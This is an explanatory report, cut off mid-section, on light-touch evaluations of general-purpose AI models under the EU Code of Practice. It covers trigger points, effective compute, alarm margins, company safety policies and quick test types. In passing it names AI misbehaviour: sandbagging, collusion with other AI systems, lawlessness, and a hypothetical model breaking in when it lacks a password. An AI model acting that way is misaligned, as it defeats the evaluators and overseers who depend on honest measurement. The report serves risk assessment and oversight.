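# Light-touch evaluations of general-purpose AI models between full risk assessments

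## What a light-touch evaluation is and how it differs from a full assessment

A light-touch evaluation is a quick, usually automated test that a developer runs on an AI model between full assessments of its risks. It might be a few hundred exam questions on virology, or a set of small hacking exercises that a script scores overnight. The developer uses it to judge whether the model has changed enough since the last full assessment to need closer examination.

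The term comes from European regulation. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. TheXode of Practice's Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") applies only to the most capable of these models. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the phrase "lighter-touch model evaluations", which CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, shortened to "light-touch".

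The harm at issue is systemic risk, the legal term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Companies that sign the Code must always examine four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

### The life of a model

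A developer first pre-trains the model by feeding it a very large body of text, images and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts that data well. This can take months. Along the way, engineers save snapshots of the model, which they can test much as they would a finished product. Next comes post-training, in which shorter rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests, reason at length or use tools. Staff often use the model internally before customers do, for instance to write code or help build its successor.

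The developer then releases the model. The Act calls this "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the EU. After release, the developer usually keeps changing the model by adding tools, training it further, letting it compute for longer before answering, or offering a cheaper compressed version. Eventually, the developer stops offering the model.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and whatever the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. The provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. The Commission defines a model this broadly because developers distil large models into small ones, store weights at lower precision and merge the weights of several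 versions, so any finer boundary would be hard to draw. Two products with different names and prices can therefore count as one model.

A separate rule covers other companies that modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (the total calculation used in training).

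Light-touch testing follows almost directly from this view of the lifecycle. If every later version is the same model, a provider cannot avoid its duties by renaming an update, but it also does not need to do a full new assessment after each round of fine-tuning. It must instead assess the model continuously. The European Commission describes a mix of ongoing measures and "more comprehensive and thorough measures" at regular intervals and before key decisions. Light-touch evaluations are among the ongoing measures.

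Under the Code's glossary, when signatories assess risk, "the model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A quick test of the public chatbot alone may therefore miss the version that matters most.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Evaluators distinguish three things a test might measure. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a web server and writing a program that exploits it. A propensity is something it tends to do. For example, if the same model needs a password it does not have during routine maintenance, it might tend to stop and report the problem, or it might tend to break in. An affordance is something the model's tools, access and setting allow it to do. An internet connection is an affordance, and so is the absence of a person who approves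 each step.

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. These include offensive cyber capabilities and less familiar propensities such as "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness", meaning that a model acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have.

The distinction matters for quick tests because any of the three can change while the other two stay the same. Giving a released model a tool for running code does not change its weights and probably will not change its score on a multiple-choice test, but it does allow the model to act on its knowledge. Training that makes a model more persistent can leave its knowledge unchanged while considerably changing how it behaves when something blocks its way.

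A single score also mixes the three together. A model that fails a hacking exercise may lack the skill, have refused, or have lacked a tool it needed. Evaluators separate these explanations through elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, more tools, more computing time or extra training. Elicitation takes effort and accounts for much of the difference in cost between a light test and a full one.

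### How Measure 1.2 fits the pieces together

The Code consists of ten commitments, each divided into measures. Measure 1.2 is the one that creates light-touch evaluations, and it has two layers.

The first layer runs all the time. Signatories conduct light-touch evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as a date or an amount of training compute. Once the model is on the market, they also gather information about it from its use and from people outside the company, which is called post-market monitoring. They take account of serious incidents as well. Based on these three inputs, they broaden or deepen their assessment or start a full one, and adjust the model's safeguards.

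The second layer is the full assessment, in which the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. A signatory must complete this process at least before it places the model on the market, and must repeat it when its earlier case for calling the risks acceptable has materially weakened (Measure 7.6). It may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still hold.

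A provider can investigate one risk more closely without repeating the full assessment. For example, if a snapshot of the model halfway through training scores far higher than expected on biology questions, the provider could bring in virologists and run harder tests on that risk without reopening its analysis of cyberattacks or manipulation. A serious incident can also justify a wider assessment, even if every automated test gives the same result as last month.

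Signatories must describe and justify their trigger points in a document called the Safety and Security Framework. A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the legal compute threshold. It must then confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release. Since companies plan their compute use in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. A company new to these rules may therefore have to choose its trigger points around the start of training, before it has any results from the model.

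### The two kinds of evaluation compared

Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for evaluations in a full assessment, but light-touch evaluations are exempt from it. The comparison below covers only testing. A full assessment also includes written risk scenarios, estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a decision on whether to proceed.

| | Light-touch evaluation | Evaluation in a full assessment |
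|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pick up signs that the risk has changed, and inform the choice to look further | Supply evidence for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable |
| Occasion | Trigger points that the provider chooses and justifies | At least before release, and again when the case for acceptable risk has materially weakened |
| Rigour | No specific standard | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
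| Elicitation | No specific standard | At least state of the art; must match the skill of likely misusers and the tools and setting of expected use |
| Access to the model | No specific standard | As appropriate, the model's internal activations, raw outputs, written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Staff | No specific standard | Technical skill plus knowledge of the risk, for instance a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field |
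| Time | No specific standard | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most cases |
| Outside evaluators | No duty to involve them | A duty, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified |
| Reporting | Trigger points go in the Framework; the AI Office can ask for test records | Model Report to the AI Office, normally by release, with methods, results and sample outputs |

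A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting. This requires a large enough sample, questions that have not leaked into the training data, and repeated runs under different conditions. A test has external validity if its result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get the same result.

The elicitation standard requires evaluators to draw out at least as much from the model as a malicious user could, and to guard against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. A quiz that takes the model's first answer to each question doesn't meet either requirement.

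The 20 business days are an example of an appropriate period, not a fixed minimum. Besides running the test, evaluators spend much of that time building or adapting it, finding bugs, and reading the outputs to see whether a refusal or a software fault has lowered the score. An existing automated test is faster because it skips most of that work, but this also means that a wrong score may go unnoticed.

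Light-touch evaluations and full assessments have similar reporting requirements. Signatories must keep a detailed description of all the model evaluations they conduct under the Code, including light-touch ones, along with the results, and the AI Office can request it. The Model Report, in which a provider justifies its decision to release a model, must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so an alarming result from a quick test halfway through training would belong there too.

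### Why the lighter kind exists

Full assessments can be slow compared with how often a developer changes its models. If a company releases four models in seven weeks, or 35 business days, the three gaps between releases average about 12 business days at most. That is fewer than the 20 that the Code treats as suitable for most evaluations.

The company could keep that pace without skipping anything by testing several models in parallel and starting long before launch. But parallel testing needs more specialists, and the problem gets worse during a training run because there may be many snapshots worth checking. Evaluating six snapshots one after another, at 20 business days each, would take 120 business days, or nearly half a working year, and the training run might well end before the evaluators reached the third snapshot.

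EU law also gives regulators a reason to use light-touch evaluations, because it requires them to keep the burdens they impose in proportion to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to AI testing through a three-part legal test. A regulator should not demand a more burdensome evaluation if a less burdensome one can answer the question well enough.

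Proportionality does not excuse haste, though. When weighing the burden on a provider, Mougan and colleagues would also ask how far its constraints are "self-inflicted", as a crowded launch schedule clearly is. Light-touch evaluations are for the period between full assessments, and they do not replace the full assessment before a model first reaches the market, however fast the company wants to move.

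### What the Code leaves open

A full assessment must follow Appendix 3, which has five parts and several pages of requirements. The guidance on light-touch evaluations says little more than that they "need not adhere to Appendix 3 (e.g. automated evaluations)" and should come at "appropriate trigger points". It sets no minimum number of tests and does not specify which of the four risks a test must cover, how many questions it needs, what tools the model should have, or who should read the results. It also names no score that obliges a provider to look further. On a literal reading, one multiple-choice test a year would qualify as a light-touch programme.

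That reading is probably wrong. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a quiz too crude to detect a dangerous change would not be suitable. Signatories also recognise in the opening recital that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk.

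The recital is also hard to interpret, because a light-touch test is less advanced by design and few quick tests rule anything out conclusively. One way to reconcile the passages is to judge the continuous process as a whole, with light tests, monitoring and incident reports each covering gaps in the others. The text allows this reading but does not establish that it is correct.

### Legal status and official guidance

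The AI Act is binding, but following the Code is voluntary. By default, a model falls under the systemic-risk rules once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies and those that give their models' weights away. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

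Companies sign the Code because it makes compliance with the Act easier to prove. CSET explains that regulators will presume a company complies if it adheres to the Code, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code. Most of the relevant providers have since signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company that doesn't sign has no duty to run "lighter-touch" evaluations under that name, but it still has to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

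The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. During the year in between, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, treated signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but it prefers to start with technical discussions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

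As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on light-touch evaluations, though it has worked on other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers outside testers, who matter mainly for full assessments. The AI Office may have come closest to addressing light-touch evaluations at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, where its staff presented ways that data on how people use a released model can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright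 obligations*.

The closest thing to an official view on light tests comes from Mougan and colleagues, several of whom, including both lead authors, work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. They propose starting with low-cost tests and moving to heavier ones if the results are inconclusive, the model has reached the top of the scale, or the scores suggest a higher risk. In an endnote, they link this procedure to the lighter-touch evaluations of Measure 1.2. They also report, from a series of workshops the AI Office convened, that nobody yet has a clear and scientifically grounded method for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate.

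## Choosing when to test

A light-touch evaluation is only useful if someone runs it after a model has changed and before the change does harm. The European Commission's Code lets each provider choose its own trigger points and gives six kinds as examples: time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute and affordances. Most providers will need several kinds, because each tracks only one source of change.

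### The six kinds of trigger

The simplest option is to test on a fixed schedule. A provider might test every month or every six months, whether or not it has recorded any change to the model. Scheduled tests pick up gradual changes that nobody records as an event. Users find better prompts, and programmers write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and retry after a mistake. Old scores can therefore become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound for this reason. Scheduled tests also pick up the combined effect of small fine-tuning updates that each seemed too minor to test.

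When tests are held on fixed dates, the amount of change between them can differ widely because the pace of progress varies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. The figures give log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before (here, a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code), so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With a test every six months, it would have fallen by about 0.011 between tests in 2024 and by about 0.078 in mid-2026. The recent rate is based on few models, and a broader measure shows a milder change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many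 benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before.

Training compute is easier to tie to the model itself. A provider plans it months ahead and can measure it at any time, so a compute trigger is simple to set in advance and hard to dispute afterwards. The trigger is meant for the long pre-training run, when a model may be gaining ability every week but has no users yet and no launch date that would prompt anyone to test it. It misses gains from better training methods, better data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs and acquires much of its ability with a fraction of the compute.

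Stage triggers cover what happens after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss (a measure of prediction error), but o3 scored 149 for capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. A trigger based only on pre-training would not have distinguished the two models, but a test after each phase of post-training might have detected the difference.

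Stages can be long, though. If a reinforcement learning phase lasts three months, a test at the end comes too late for problems that arose in the first month. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes the stricter rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A provider could also set compute or calendar triggers for tests during the phase.

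Access triggers fire when more people, or different people, can use the model, such as a second team inside the company, a few outside testers, paying customers, or anyone who downloads the weights. More users bring more attempts at misuse and more unforeseen situations. Repeating a biology quiz at this point is nearly pointless, since the same weights will give about the same score. A more useful test would check something the new users affect, such as how well the model's refusals hold up against people determined to get around them. Access triggers miss new behaviour among existing users. For example, a team with permission to use a model for writing code may start letting it run experiments overnight without needing new access.

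Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. A recital of the Code lists it among the things a risk assessment should consider. It can matter a great deal for tasks where a computer can check the result, such as breaking into a test server. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64% in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰) and over 99% in 100. A provider who raises the default limit on reasoning, or launches a mode that runs many attempts in parallel, changes what the model can achieve without further training.

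An inference trigger tied to the provider's own settings won't prompt a test when a customer runs the model a thousand times in a loop, or when a price cut makes that affordable. A light test that limits attempts and tools could also miss gains in the model's real-world ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers began using more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning, but one benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

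Affordance triggers respond to new tools and permissions, such as a web browser, an email account, a memory that lasts between sessions, or the right to act without a person's approval. They work well for large, deliberate changes. Small permissions are harder to handle because they can be risky in combination. Reading internal files may seem harmless, and so may sending messages, but a model that can do both can leak the files. Customers also connect their own tools. Sometimes a model gets access by accident, such as through a badly configured test environment, and no trigger fires because nobody decided to grant that access.

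### METR's example set

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has written a specimen policy that companies can copy and adapt. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in its version of November 2025, commits an imaginary developer to lighter-touch tests at these points:

- at each doubling of effective compute (explained below);
- after each post-training phase;
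- before new teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the company uses it to run significant internal operations;
- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

At each point the developer works out which risk tier the model is now in, and applies the safeguards for that tier.

Three of the six triggers come before a decision, so a bad test result can stop the new team, tool or use. The other three come after the model has changed. A developer can't test the effect of doubling compute until it has trained the model that far, so it has to leave a safety margin for any capabilities the model might gain between tests.

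The list covers most of the Code's examples and adds benchmark results, so one test can trigger another. It omits inference compute, unless that counts among "other abilities", and doesn't schedule light tests by date. METR uses dates only for the full assessment, which the developer repeats every six months for its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the repeat if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report to the AI Office, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already judged acceptable. Under this scheme, better scaffolding could raise a released model's abilities for several months without triggering a light test, though post-market monitoring might detect the change.

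METR writes in the introduction that it does not consider the example state of the art, and that the example is not what it would recommend if there were no regulations to meet. Where the Code requires a justification of the trigger points, METR has left a bracketed note for the company to fill in, so it gives no argument for choosing a doubling instead of a tripling or a 50% increase. A company that copies the list still has to supply that justification, which is the harder part of the work.

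### Effective compute

Raw compute is a poor guide to ability when training methods improve. Two runs of 10²⁵ operations, three years apart, will produce very different models. Effective compute corrects for this. In its simplest form,

effective compute = raw compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference.

The reference is a training recipe the developer already knows well, usually an earlier model's, and its efficiency is 1 by definition. If a new recipe gets the same performance from a third of the compute, its efficiency is 3. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations with that recipe then has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

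Engineers have to measure the new model's relative efficiency. They train models of several sizes with the reference recipe and plot performance against compute. They then extend the curve, score the new model on the same material, and read off how much compute the reference recipe would have needed to reach that score. Dividing that amount by the compute the new model used gives its relative efficiency.

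Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the idea in much the same way. A K-fold increase means that a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as it would have if the baseline's training compute had been multiplied by K. Anthropic planned to track this during pretraining using a weighted mix of datasets relevant to the dangers it worried about, such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and kept the option of replacing it.

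An effective compute trigger defined this way is already a kind of light-touch evaluation, because the developer has to score the model on some task to know whether effective compute has doubled. The result depends on the task chosen. A training recipe might be three times as efficient on code but hardly better on virology, so a developer who tracks general text prediction could miss a doubling in the domain that matters.

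Efficiency also varies with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers in which a new model design is 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Developers like to try ideas on small models first because this takes less compute. A developer who applied the 1.1 figure to the large run would estimate its effective compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ instead of 4 × 10²⁵, an underestimate of almost two doublings.

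In practice, small-scale measurements can also differ widely from other estimates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than doubled each year. Estimates for frontier models, discussed at the end of this section, range from three to sixty times a year. A provider that tracked recipes and ignored data would have missed most of the gain Patel and Han found.

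Outsiders can't easily check any of this. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A precise figure for a training recipe's efficiency is very likely such information. The AI Office can demand such records from a provider in the EU, but the public will mostly have to take an effective compute trigger on trust.

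### How spacing sets the margin

Suppose a training run grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations with a fixed recipe, so that raw and effective compute rise in proportion. Testing at each doubling gives three interim tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Testing at each fourfold increase gives only one, at 4 × 10²⁵, because the run ends before reaching 16 × 10²⁵.

These tests are unevenly spaced in time. If the computers deliver 10²⁴ operations a day, the run takes 90 days, and the doubling tests fall on days 10, 30 and 70. Training compute doubles once in the forty days between the second and third tests, just as it does in the first ten days.

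Now add a risk score. Say that past models show it can rise by up to 6 points with each doubling, and that the company must not let it pass 60. A snapshot that scores 57 looks safe, but by the next doubling it could reach 63. The alarm has to go off early enough that a model just below it can't cross the limit before the next test, and for doubling triggers that means at 54 or lower. With fourfold triggers the score can rise by 12 points between tests, so the alarm must sit at 48 or lower. In general,

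alarm ≤ limit − (largest rise per doubling) × log₂(spacing),

where the spacing is 2 for doublings, 4 for fourfold steps, and so on. The table applies this to the same run.

| Test at each | Interim tests between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Largest rise between tests | Highest safe alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 3 | 6 points | 54 |
| Fourfold increase | 1 | 12 points | 48 |
| Sixfold increase | 1 | about 15.5 points | 44 |
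| Tenfold increase | 0 | about 20 points | 40 |

A provider can thus test less often if it sets a lower alarm threshold, but it will get more false alarms. Many harmless models will score between 40 and 54, which would trigger a closer look under the tenfold schedule but not under the doubling schedule. If closer looks need virologists and three weeks of work, running the automated test more often probably costs less.

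The calculation assumes that results arrive at once, but training usually continues while the evaluators work. If they need five days to score and check the snapshot from day 10, the run will have moved from 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations by the time they finish. That is another third of a doubling, worth about 2 points, so the alarm would have to drop from 54 to 52. Pausing the run would avoid this but leave very expensive computers idle.

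The 6-point figure is the weak point. It should be the largest plausible rise, because a schedule built on the average rise will fail in about half the cases where it is needed. It also has to come from earlier models, and the next one may not follow the same pattern. A new post-training method can raise a score in one step by as much as several doublings would, which is a good reason to test after each phase instead of widening the margin to cover such jumps.

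Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model came out just below a danger threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. With the numbers above, a model at 56 has 4 points of margin left, or two thirds of a doubling in training compute, so the next test should come before compute has grown by 59%.

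### What developers have committed to

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison on METR's website, reports that nine of twelve published company policies address how often to evaluate models. The exceptions are those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The nine range from giving a specific number to stating a general intention, and numbers have become less common in the largest developers' policies.

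Anthropic used to have the most exact rule for when to test. Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025, staff routinely ran a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had built up. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for such improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it. Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive testing within about a month of a model's meeting either condition.

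The preliminary assessment was a light-touch evaluation, though it wasn't called one. The fourfold and six-month figures determined only when a full assessment had to follow. The preliminary assessment was simply to be done "routinely".

Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model affects the analysis. For an internal model, the discussion is due within 30 days of the company deciding that the model falls under the policy. These deadlines apply to publication, and the tests behind a report may take place much earlier. The policy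 no longer defines "significantly more capable" with a number, so an outsider can't tell when the discussion is due. Anthropic handles legal duties that go beyond the policy in separate documents, and trigger points for the EU would belong there.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from fixed testing intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision dropped both figures and stated an intention to evaluate the most powerful models regularly. Sixfold spacing needs a wide margin, as the table shows, but readers could use the figure to calculate how wide.

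OpenAI names trigger points in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. The document says OpenAI "may from time to time" run light touch evaluations to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new version of its Model Report. The trigger points "may include" the release of an updated model and cases where OpenAI has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

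The first of these conditions is clear enough, but it applies late, once the update is finished. The second is nearly circular, because a light-touch evaluation is meant to find out whether the risk has changed, and OpenAI would need some reason to think it has before running one. User reports or monitoring data could provide that reason for a model on the market, but are much less likely to do so for a snapshot in training. The passage also gives no compute figure or time interval. OpenAI does schedule a heavier process, deciding every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating, with exceptions much like METR's.

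The full framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU may be more specific than the summary, and OpenAI's other commitments fill some of the gap. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs capability evaluations during development as well as before deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, staff use and public release. The protections for research focus on containing the model in a sealed environment, those for staff use on alignment tests and close monitoring, and those for public release on misuse and misalignment at scale. The alignment tests for staff use come closest to a stage trigger in the Code's sense.

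SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has graded how firm such commitments are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve company policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Continuous monitoring, the heading closest to the timing of tests, belongs to a group of criteria called risk treatment. The median score for that group was 21%, and a company that matched the best commitment among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%.

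Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments in the companies' documents, which may differ from what the companies do; a company with a vague policy may test every week. Their criticism of discretionary wording still applies to the timing of tests. They found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its word, and OpenAI's passage on light tests uses both "may" and "appropriate". They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

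Companies have an understandable reason to avoid numbers. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and a missed fourfold trigger is much easier to prove than a failure to test "regularly". The Code gives companies a reason to use numbers by requiring a justification, but that text goes to the AI Office and the public may never see it.

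### When better algorithms drive the gains

Compute triggers are based on the idea that models trained with more compute are more capable. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If a provider had released those models and set its first trigger at 10²⁶ raw operations, it would have run no compute-triggered tests on most of them.

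That is a strong argument against using raw compute as the main trigger, but a weaker one against effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. The difficulty with effective compute is that it grows quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, effective compute doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 6 months, or about 4.6 months, even if training runs get no larger.

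The rate of algorithmic progress is far from settled. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year, including post-training, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute to reach a given level of ability. The older standard estimate, for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, is about 3 times a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute doubles in | Effective compute quadruples in |
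|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 9.3 months |
| 16 times | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 4.1 months |

The higher figures measure how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has it, so they may overstate how fast the best models improve. A company's efficiency also grows less smoothly than the table implies. It jumps when engineers adopt a new training recipe, which they rarely do in the middle of a training run.

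The effect therefore shows up mainly in the next model. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and another with 10²⁵ the next, using methods six times as efficient. The new run matches the old model's effective compute after a sixth of its training, doubles it after a third, doubles it again after two thirds, and finishes at 6 × 10²⁵. A provider that counts effective compute would test at both doublings, while one that counts raw operations would have no reason to test before the end, because the run is no larger than the last.

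Pretraining loss is another possible measure. It reflects better data and training recipes without anyone having to estimate their efficiency, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their progress. But it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds, including the gains that separate o3 from GPT-4o, and only a test after post-training can catch those. Lorica reports Anthropic's further worry that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. This worry is smaller when the threshold only triggers a test, because a company that crosses it doesn't have to halt training.

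Fixed test dates are still a useful backstop for changes that the other triggers miss. Under Anthropic's old rule, for example, six months of accumulated improvements were enough to trigger an assessment even without a fourfold gain. The longest safe interval between tests depends on the rate of progress. On the earlier scale of 6 points per doubling, with a limit of 60, testing every six months requires an alarm at about 52 if efficiency grows sixfold a year, and at about 42 if it grows sixtyfold.

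## Choosing the quick tests

When a trigger fires, the provider needs a test ready to run that measures what is most likely to have changed. Developers mainly use four kinds: question sets, short tasks with tools, repeated refusal and jailbreak tests, and automated audits, in which one model probes another.

| Kind of test | What goes in | Scoring | Rough time and computing cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
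| Question set | 300 exam questions | A script checks the answers against a key, or a second model grades them | Minutes to hours; about $6 | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Short tasks with tools | About 50 tasks in a sealed computer environment | A script checks the end result | Hours to a day; about $20 to $160 | Cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Refusal and jailbreak test | 300 harmful requests, each in 10 disguises | A grader model marks each reply safe or unsafe | Hours; about $50 | Misuse of any kind |
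| Automated audit | 100 short descriptions of scenarios | A judge model rates each conversation | Hours; about $200 | Loss of control; manipulation |

The cost of tool tasks comes from the real runs described below. The other costs are rough estimates that leave out staff time. They assume answers of one or two thousand tokens (short pieces of text), audits of 30 turns, and prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. More realistically, a comparison based mostly on automated benchmarks takes days in total, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

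### Question sets

Question sets need the fewest resources and are the usual choice for biological and chemical risk. The Future of Life Institute has tabulated the tests in several companies' 2025 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with multiple-choice questions on virology, laboratory protocols, cloning and biological sequences, plus a set on knowledge that could help with weapons. xAI used similar published sets for Grok 4.

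A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Google DeepMind's own report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. That comparison is enough to show a change, but an expert score also shows whether a test can still rule out a risk.

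Exams work poorly on a snapshot from early in training because the model may not yet follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring the model's prediction error, or perplexity, on scientific text instead.

### Short tasks with tools

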